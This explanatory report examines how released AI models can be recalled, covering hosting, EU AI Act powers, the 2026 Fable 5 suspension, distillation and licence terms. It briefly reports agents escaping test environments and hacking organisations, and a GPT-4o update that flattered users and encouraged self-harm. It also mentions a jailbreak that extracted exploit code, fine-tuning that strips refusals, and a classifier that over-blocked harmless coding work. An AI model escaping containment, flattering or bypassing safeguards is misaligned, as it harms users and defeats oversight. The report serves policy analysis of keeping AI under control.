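# Keeping released AI models recallable: hosting, licences, tamper-resistant safeguards, attestation and hardware locks

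## What it takes to recall an AI model

Recalling an AI model means trying to stop copies already in other people's hands from running, or to get them back or replace them. Carmakers and drug companies recall products routinely, but the idea is new in AI law. The European Commission gained the power to request a recall of a general-purpose model only in August 2026. Whether such a recall could work depends mostly on how the developer chose to release the model. A developer can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but normally not one it has published for download. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways to make published models easier to recall, including revocable licences, safeguards that resist tampering, weights that need a key, and chips that run only with permission.

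### Why a copied model keeps working

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of code. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good, and from then on they determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open source" traditionally means the code, data and methods are public too, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch. Many releases that developers call open lack the training data, but this hardly matters for a recall, because a holder needs only the weights and the code to run them.

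To run a model, a program loads the weights into memory and combines them arithmetically with the user's input to produce an answer. The developer plays no part in this calculation, so a copy of the weights keeps working after the developer has changed its mind, gone bankrupt or received a court order. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) count this as a benefit of running a model on one's own hardware, because the user keeps stable access to the same version without outside dependencies. A hospital or a bank might choose an open-weight model for that reason.

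If a developer ships the model with a program that asks for permission before each run, the holder can delete the check, because they have that program too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* about the filters that developers place around a model to catch harmful requests. They consider these filters worth releasing alongside the weights, but note that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them.

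Anyone who holds a copy of a model still needs hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, or about $200,000 of chips before the cost of servers. An 8-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model (trained to imitate R1 using R1's outputs) could run on a personal computer. Holders who cannot buy the chips can often rent them from a cloud company. Hardware costs therefore limit who can run the largest models, but they don't give the developer a way to switch off a model it has released.

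Holders can also change the models they download. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. It can teach a model legal drafting or a new language, and it can also remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safety training by accident while fine-tuning for something else. Holders also merge models and compress them to fit smaller machines. Any model made by modifying, merging or compressing another's weights is a derivative of it, and people copy and publish derivatives just as they do originals.

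Hosted access avoids all of these problems. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. Users send requests, usually through an API (a channel through which one program calls another), and receive only the outputs. The host can identify its users and block any of them at any time. It can also cut off everyone at once. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend two Claude models.

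Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how much a recall depends on how the model was released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, and which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but every earlier copy would have kept running.

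Between these two routes lie several intermediate ones. The table orders them by how much control the developer keeps.

| Release option | Where the weights sit | What it takes to stop a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer's own servers | The developer switches the model off or substitutes another |
| Hosted by partners | Servers of cloud companies under contract | The partner acts on the developer's instruction |
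| Locked weights | Holders' machines, but useless without a key or approved hardware | The issuer stops renewing the key, and the lock holds |
| Restricted download | Machines of holders the developer has approved | Each holder deletes its copy, by agreement or under legal pressure |
| Free download | Anyone's machines | Each holder deletes its copy; the developer may not know who they are |

A developer can move down this table at any time but can rarely move back up. This is the main argument for staged release, where the developer starts with partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only once it is satisfied.

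### Recall, withdrawal, revocation and replacement

People who promise that a model "can be pulled" may mean any of four different things.

Withdrawal ends further supply. The developer takes down the download page, so new users can no longer get the file from there, but existing copies keep working. Revocation ends a permission, which may be legal, as when a developer terminates a licence, or technical, as when it cancels a key. Terminating a licence makes further use unlawful but does not interrupt it. Cancelling a key does interrupt use if the weights cannot run without the key. Replacement means supplying a corrected version. The developer of a hosted service can switch every user over on its own, but each holder of downloaded weights has to install the new file and discard the old one. Recall is the most demanding of the four because it has to change what happens on machines that belong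 to other people.

The European Union's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, once deployers have it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system still in the supply chain off the market. The July 2026 amendments did not change either definition. The amended text is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, and the earlier text is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

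These definitions depend on the aim of a measure, not its result, so a provider that sincerely asked every customer to delete a model would arguably have carried out a recall even if half of them ignored it. They also leave out hobbyists with a copy at home, because the Act defines a "deployer" as someone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The "market" in the definition of withdrawal is the Union market, so a provider could withdraw a system in Europe while continuing to supply it elsewhere.

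Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that puts it to use. The Commission's recall power, however, concerns models, and Article 3 does not define the recall of a model. The natural course is to apply the system definition to models, but the Act does not provide for this.

The European Commission's power to request a recall is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Under the current text on the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The recall clause has no such condition, though Lawfare's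 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats recall as the extreme case. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models for the Commission, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), adds procedural rights for providers. Even if the Commission is determined, some time may therefore pass before the provider has a duty to act.

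The recall power can cover models that are free to download. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies however the provider places the model on the market, and giving a model away counts as supplying it if this happens in the course of a commercial activity.

Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models that day. Article 111 gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply with their obligations, according to the consolidated law as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever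 is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission has talked about recall more than it has used it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for Brussels to raise the measure publicly in connection with specific incidents. By 6 December the Commission was weighing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, but it had so far "only sent requests for information" to the two companies (Stanciuc, 2026,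 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies host their main models. It is still unclear what the Commission would accept as a recall of a model that anyone can download.

One hint of how the Commission might read Article 93 comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July and bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Its explanatory text says that when users get around a provider's safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and it names open-source releases as an example. If the Commission reads Article 93 in the same way, it will ask less of providers that have less control, which would be fair to them but would leave the copies running.

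### The work a recall involves

Whatever the law requires, someone has to carry out the recall. This involves four tasks, and a proposal for keeping models recallable should be judged by how well it handles each one.

To recall a model, someone must find the copies. The developer of a hosted model can check its own records. For a published model, the download count is a poor guide to who holds a copy. An automated system may download the same file every night, and a single download can supply a whole company or a mirror site in another country. Casper and colleagues observe that decentralised use makes the spread of open-weight models hard to track, even for researchers who set out to study it.

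The copies must then stop running. A developer can ask holders to delete them, a court can order holders to do so, a key can expire, or a chip can block further use. A request works only if the holder agrees, and a court order only where the court can enforce it. Keys and chips depend on a mechanism that the holder cannot remove, which most of the technical work on recall is an attempt to build.

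Derivatives are a separate problem because a search for exact copies of the original will miss them. A fine-tuned version is a different file, usually under a different name. There may be a great many of them. Hugging Face, the main public repository, had more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Models also pass between several parties, often across jurisdictions, so the person running a derivative may never have dealt with the original developer. Somebody has to decide which derivatives the recall should cover, since fine-tuning may have removed the defect in some and made it worse in others. A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so it is not a derivative, but it may have acquired the capability that prompted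 the recall.

Last, someone has to verify that the recall worked. A developer can see that its own servers have stopped running the model, but for copies elsewhere it usually has only the holder's word. Even if the holder deletes the file in good faith, it may later be restored from a backup. Remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running, can confirm that a known machine has stopped using the model, but it cannot detect copies on unknown machines.

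### Who holds the copies

How hard these tasks are depends on the people at the other end. Three kinds of holder are worth distinguishing.

A cooperative holder stops using the model when asked. Most large companies with legal departments and a relationship with the developer are cooperative, at least when a replacement is available. An inattentive holder does not object to stopping but fails to act, for example because the notice went to someone who has left or because the model is inside a product that nobody maintains. An unwilling holder understands the request but intends to keep the model, perhaps because a business depends on it or because they want to do harm.

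Most cooperative holders will stop using a recalled model if they get a clear notice and a good replacement. For inattentive holders, the model has to stop working when they do nothing. A key lease can do this, using a decryption key that expires unless the issuer renews it. Stopping an unwilling holder requires either a lock that survives deliberate attack or legal force. People often make the mistake of demonstrating a recall mechanism on cooperative users and then offering it as protection against hostile ones.

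People also move between these groups. A firm that would gladly swap a faulty model for a better one may become unwilling if the replacement is weaker or breaks the firm's products.

### Two tests of success

The first way to judge a recall is by the share of copies still running afterwards:

R = Σ s(1 − pq)

The sum runs over the types of holder. For each type, s is its share of all copies before the recall, p is the chance that the recall reaches a given copy, and q is the chance that a copy stops once the recall has reached it. The chance that a copy survives is therefore 1 − pq, and weighting this by s and summing gives R, the expected share of all copies that survive. R ranges from zero for a complete recall to one for a complete failure.

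Because p and q multiply, moderate weaknesses compound. Reaching 90% of copies and stopping 90% of those leaves 19% running. Inattentive holders may never receive a notice, or may receive it and not read it, and better contact records raise only p. For unwilling holders, q is close to zero unless a lock or legal threat raises it. Without either, notifying them makes almost no difference, and R cannot fall much below their share of the copies.

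R has two weaknesses in practice. It changes over time, so a developer should report it with a date and with the recall time, which is the interval between the decision to recall and the moment a given copy stops. The more serious weakness is that s is a share of all copies, and nobody knows how many copies of a freely downloadable model exist. A developer that calculates R from its registered customers will make the model look more recallable than it is, because the copies it doesn't know about are also the ones it is least likely to reach.

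The second, stricter test is whether any unrestrained copy remains, meaning one that somebody can run without limits the developer can enforce. If each of n copies stops with chance pq, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is (pq)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With a thousand copies, each with a 99.9% chance of stopping, R is only 0.1%, but the chance that they all stop is only about 37%. Real copies are not independent, since one cloud company may shut down hundreds together, but a single unwilling holder whose q is zero makes the chance zero regardless of what the others do.

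R is the right measure for an ordinary defect, such as giving bad dosage advice or flattering vulnerable people. The harm from such a defect grows roughly with the number of people using the model, so a recall that stops 95% of use prevents about 95% of the future harm. Here s should stand for shares of use rather than shares of files, because one busy server matters more than a hundred idle laptops. The few remaining copies are a minor problem, and most people running them would be glad to have the fix.

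If a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, the harm depends on whether the wrong person has a copy, not on how many people use it. That person is by definition an unwilling holder. Anyone who keeps a copy can also republish it, so an R of nearly zero may rise much higher within days. The any-copy test therefore applies, and it is very hard to see how a developer could pass it for a model that has been freely downloadable for even a short time.

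A recall that fails the stricter test can still be useful. Removing a model from the main repositories makes it much less accessible, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, even though no reliable method stops the copies already in circulation. For the largest models, hardware costs further limit who can run them, and a cloud company that refuses to run a recalled model removes the cheapest alternative to buying the hardware. These measures reduce the number of people who could misuse the capability and may allow time to prepare defences. They work best against people with little skill or money, and a developer that publishes weights expecting to recall them later should assume that a capable adversary will keep a copy.

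## Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

When a developer hosts its model, every authorised copy runs on machines that the developer or a contracted partner controls. In the formula for R, the chance of reaching each copy and the chance of stopping it are therefore both close to one. Recalling the model is then mostly an operational job. In June 2026, Anthropic had to do it in one evening for a model that had been on sale for three days.

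### How a host switches a model off

A program that uses a hosted model sends requests containing the model's identifier, a short name such as "claude-fable-5". The host's software looks up the name and passes the request to a machine that has the matching weights loaded. To recall the model, engineers change the lookup so the name no longer leads to those machines. They do not have to delete the weights, so they can reverse the recall later.

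Developers also have to decide what happens to requests that still use the recalled model's name. The service can reject them with an error or send them to a fallback, usually an older or weaker model. An error stops every program that depends on the recalled model until somebody edits it. A fallback keeps those programs running, but they may behave differently without their owners noticing, which is a problem for a bank that spent months testing the original. A good compromise is to return an error that names the fallback and let customers agree in advance to automatic switching. Work in progress is harder to handle. *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, describes a model that can work by itself on tasks lasting several days, and cutting it off partway through may leave a code base half-edited.

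Large developers also sell through cloud companies, and a recalled model has to be shut off separately in each sales channel. When Fable 5 went on sale, AWS (2026) offered it in two ways. Amazon Bedrock runs models within AWS's infrastructure, while Claude Platform on AWS is a service that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own platform directly, but it has to ask AWS to withdraw it from Bedrock. Some customers reach models through gateways, which forward requests to many developers' models under one account. A gateway cannot supply a model that its hosts refuse to run, but its operator still has to explain the failure to customers who may have no contract with the developer.

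The host then tells customers what has stopped, what they can use instead and when to expect news. It should also test the recall from an ordinary customer's account, on every channel and in every region, because a configuration change can take time to spread. Once the cause is fixed, the host restores the original model, puts back an earlier version or supplies a corrected one.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut-off

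On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous, especially in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

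On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It therefore shut both models off for everyone and left its other models running. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

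Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm Eastern, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:01 pm the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that he could still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps. At 9:26 pm AWS posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves that notice, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* confirms it.

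Willison had meanwhile written a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. The error message contained an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

The recall time was probably shorter than that, because it runs from the decision to recall. Anthropic must have decided between 5:21 pm, when the directive came, and 8:50 pm, when it announced the suspension. The recall time for Willison's access was therefore at least 69 minutes and at most 4 hours and 38 minutes. His log covers one account on Anthropic's own API. The State of AI reported that elsewhere, running sessions failed, new requests went to a weaker model, and Microsoft's services lost access too.

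For more than an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension, at least one ordinary customer could still use Fable 5. The delay seems to have done no harm, but anyone checking whether a hosted recall has worked should ask for test results or logs of requests to the model, because a status page shows only what the host has announced.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards with unusual prompts. Amazon researchers had found the method and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the Trump administration feared that hostile actors could do the same.

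Anthropic complied but objected, partly because it disputed the facts. It said the bypass was narrow and exposed none of the cyber capabilities that set Mythos apart. In its later tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it wanted its product back on sale, but the letter contained no evidence to weigh against them.

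The company also objected to the standard for a recall. It argued that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling every model that has one narrow bypass would stop almost all new releases of frontier models. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. This objection is stronger than the company's other one because it does not depend on Anthropic's own tests. But a host can reverse a recall, so officials who suspect that a narrow bypass is part of a wider one may reasonably want the model off while they check. That justifies a suspension of days more easily than one of weeks. Some observers had little sympathy for the company. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

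Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could restore access for a list of named organisations even though it could not sort its general users by nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. On 1 July, 19 days after the directive, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own platforms and promised that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

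Access through partner clouds returned unevenly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a test by a Japanese reseller in the early hours of 1 July, Eastern time. A request through Bedrock's US routing worked, but requests through its global routing failed, and another Bedrock interface returned errors indicating that the model did not exist. Bedrock's catalogue nevertheless listed Fable 5 as active in five regions, up from two at launch. A claim that a hosted model has been restored or withdrawn therefore needs to specify the access channel.

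Anthropic brought back the same model it had withdrawn. Only the classifiers had changed, according to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), an announcement from the web-hosting company Vercel. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and within days some users complained that the model had become worse. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could impose this fix on every user at once, which it could not have done with downloaded copies.

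### Rolling back a fault in behaviour

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 was a more ordinary, voluntary recall. After an update on 25 April, the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. By OpenAI's own account, late on Sunday 27 April staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

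OpenAI could put a recent version that was known to work behind the same name, so its customers kept a comparable model throughout. Anthropic had no earlier Fable to restore, so its customers had to use a weaker model. OpenAI could also take a day over the complete fix because its temporary one had already removed much of the fault. With a dangerous capability, a day of partial access may be enough for an attacker.

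A host can easily change which version of a model customers get when they request it by its general name, so customers may discover a faulty update only from its effects. Many hosts therefore offer dated versions that do not change. A customer who chooses one avoids surprise updates, but the host must recall that version separately if it turns out to be faulty.

### What a shut-off cannot reach

A host can stop only the copies it controls. Someone who steals the weights can keep running the model after the host disables its identifier, just as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can. If the theft goes undetected, the developer may believe that its recall was complete while a copy is running elsewhere.

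The risk of a leak grows with the number of places that hold the weights and the number of people who can reach them. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. The customer had received the weights legitimately, so the host was not breached, but the case shows that one person with access can make a restricted model public. To judge a claim that a hosted model is fully recallable, a reader needs to know who can copy the weights, including at partner companies, and whether anyone would notice. Encryption on customers' machines may reduce the risk for models that have to run there.

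Distillation trains a new model on a large number of an existing model's answers, so it can be done without stealing the weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When outsiders do it without permission, they create a problem for recall, because the host has no control over the resulting model.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distil it. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. The same month, OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to distil American models, according to Taipei Times (2026).

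Anthropic later reported higher numbers. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which notes that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Both counts rely on Anthropic's own attribution, and they cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

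Fable 5 appears to have been a target of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI state in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one illicit distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and then released its weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. By the announcement, Fable 5 had been on sale for three days in June and about two weeks in July. If the agencies are right, less than three weeks of access yielded enough data to help train a model that anyone can now download and that Anthropic cannot switch off.

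Distillation does not necessarily copy all of a model's capabilities. Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder reports that an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind those of frontier models. The US government's concern in June had been about cyber capabilities. Fable 5's classifiers may have contributed to this gap, since a distiller cannot learn from answers that the host refuses to give. Safeguards that operate while a model is on sale can therefore matter more for recall than how quickly the host later shuts it off.

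A model's ordinary outputs also remain after a recall. Customers have already put its code into their products, acted on its advice and sent its drafts to other people. OpenAI's rollback did not help users who had followed GPT-4o's encouragement in the days before it. If a model is recalled for writing insecure code, each customer still has to find that code and check it. The host can help if it has kept records of what the model produced and for whom.

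### Access short of the weights

In 2022 the governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative to both secrecy and open release. The developer would let people use a model, but would limit what they could do with it and guard against their modifying or reproducing it to escape those limits. Shevlane argued that this works best when the model runs in the cloud, because software on a user's own machine is much easier to alter.

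Developers can vary the terms of such access a good deal without handing over the weights.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the host still withholds | What a recall does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send requests and use the answers | The weights, the model's internal workings and control over changes | Ends use |
| Vetted access | Send requests that the host blocks for other users | The weights and internal workings | Ends use; the host can restore it for named organisations |
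| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a version on their own examples | The original and the fine-tuned weights | Ends use of the fine-tuned version too, if the host disables it |
| Supervised access to internals | Run approved experiments on how the model reaches its answers | A full copy of the weights and the freedom to experiment privately | Ends the experiments; the findings remain |

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the host trains the model on them, and the customer receives an identifier for the new version. The host therefore holds every fine-tuned version and knows which model each one came from. It does not have to search for derivatives, as it would with a published model, but it still has to check whether fine-tuning has weakened each version's safeguards. After a recall, the customer loses access to the fine-tuned version but still has the examples. It can use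 them to train another model elsewhere, but it has to repeat the testing too, and the results may be worse.

Researchers who study how models work need to read the intermediate numbers a model computes between request and answer, and to change them and see what happens. A host can run these experiments for them and return the measurements without releasing the weights. But the host can then see what the researchers are investigating, limit how much data they collect and refuse studies it dislikes. After a recall, outside researchers cannot repeat the work. A downloaded model has none of these drawbacks, so for research meant to hold the developer to account, supervised access is a weak substitute for a download.

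Developers have so far done more to vet users than to give outsiders access to model internals. AWS describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without Fable 5's limits, available only to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists outside organisations that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group METR. After the June dispute, Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and staff to help the evaluators. CAISI had by then tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. Such testing can show what a model will do for a determined user. But the promise does not mention the weights or the model's internal workings, so evaluators may still depend on Anthropic for evidence about why the model behaves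 as it does.

### What hosting costs the customer

When a host can recall a model, its customers risk losing access suddenly. AWS's documentation promised that Fable 5 would not reach the end of its life before 9 June 2027, with a run-down period of at least six months, but the directive removed it three days after launch. Vercel said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return. According to The State of AI, paying businesses lost the model at the same moment as free users. A business can prepare by testing its products on a second model, preferably from another developer, because an order against the whole company would also remove older Claude models. This costs more, and the second model may be worse at the job.

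A more selective recall would have spared some of these customers, but it needs information about them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality. If Anthropic had held verified records of nationality, it might have kept the models running for Americans. But it would also have collected sensitive information about every user, and the same records would make it easier for a government to cut off a chosen group, which is one of the abuses to weigh against any recall power.

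Hosts also want to keep what customers type. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says this is because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it would miss the pattern. The rule also applied on partner clouds. Bedrock customers had to agree to share data with Anthropic before they could use the model, and AWS warned them that this data would leave AWS's security boundary. Keeping data inside that boundary is one reason companies choose Bedrock.

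Some customers objected to the data retention terms. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the terms, and that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have little choice but to object, because of their duties of confidentiality.

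Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, which lets a business store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. The company planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers have a temporary option, described in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, to use Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic can withdraw this option, for example in response to misuse.

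Anthropic did not need stored conversations to switch Fable 5 off for everyone, but a host needs them for narrower action, such as finding the accounts behind a distillation campaign or telling a customer which answers to recheck after a fault. Leaving the records and the review with customers works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know, but it works badly if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic therefore has to be careful about whom it admits to the scheme.

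## Revocable licences and the removal of published copies

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model off as a host could, but it usually keeps some rights under a licence, which sets out who may use the model and on what terms. These rights usually allow the developer to act against individual users who break the terms, which is of little help if the model itself proves faulty and the developer wants to recall it.

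### What the licences allow

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* covers the open-weight Gemma models released before Gemma 4. The table compares it with four other licences. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model family from 2025. The original Stable Diffusion image generator came with an OpenRAIL licence, which lets anyone use and share a model but bans listed harmful uses. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that software developers used long before modern AI.

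| Licence | When the developer can end the permission | What the holder must then do | Remote restriction and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | The holder breaches any term | Delete all copies and derivatives, and stop using and distributing them | Google may restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, and may update the model |
| OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion, 2022) | The copyright permission is irrevocable, subject to the licence's conditions | No deletion duty | The developer may restrict use that breaks the licence and may update the model; holders must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
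| Llama 4 | The holder breaches any term, or sues claiming that Llama infringes its rights | Delete the Llama materials and stop using them | None |
| Apache 2.0 | The copyright permission is irrevocable; the patent permission ends if the holder brings a patent suit over the work | No deletion duty | None |
| MIT | No termination clause | No deletion duty | None |

Suppose a hospital uses Gemma 3 to summarise patients' notes and complies with every term of the licence. If Google discovers that the model misreads dosages, it can take down the download page, publish a corrected version and ask the hospital to switch. But it cannot terminate the hospital's licence, because the hospital has not breached it. Meta would be in the same position with Llama 4.

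Google might try to create a breach by adding medical summaries to its list of prohibited uses, which the terms incorporate by reference. But the terms contain no clause allowing Google to amend the agreement, and they purport to state everything the parties had agreed when the user accepted, so a court could well hold the hospital only to the earlier list. The terms also forbid unlawful use. If a regulator banned the model, anyone who kept running it would be in breach and Google could terminate the agreement, though the ban itself would then be the main restraint on use.

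The OpenRAIL duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version comes closer to a recall, since it applies even to users who have complied with the rest of the licence. It helps only if the developer has a better version to offer, and a business could argue that it is reasonable to spend months testing that version before switching.

The Gemma and OpenRAIL texts both give the developer the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but that legal right does not give the developer a way to interrupt a downloaded model. If the developer had a way, such as a cooperative host or a lock that needs a key, the clause could still matter because it would make it harder for the user to sue over the interruption. The clause covers only use that breaks the licence.

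Google has since given up these rights for new models, but older models stay under the old terms. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026 and presented the change as a way to spare developers "prescriptive terms of service". By then, users had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). Most other developers had already chosen standard open-source licences. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. Almost 650,000 of the models had a licence. Of those, 61.5% had standard open-source licences and 12.1% had licences restricting how people use the model.

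A recall clause would need a trigger other than the user's breach. It could list the triggering events, such as a confirmed safety defect or a regulator's request, and specify who decides whether one has happened and on what evidence. A right to recall at will would be simpler to draft, but few businesses would build on a model that its supplier could remove for commercial reasons.

To make the clause workable, the licence could require each holder to register a contact address or check a published recall list, and to act on any notice by a deadline. The clause should specify whether the duty to delete covers backups and derivatives, and whether a holder may keep a fine-tuned version after showing that it lacks the defect. Anyone who passes the model on would have to impose the same terms and forward recall notices. The Gemma terms already do part of this by requiring distributors to pass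 on the use restrictions as an enforceable condition. After a recall, holders would certify that they had deleted their copies, perhaps in exchange for a replacement or a refund.

### Whether a court would enforce a recall clause

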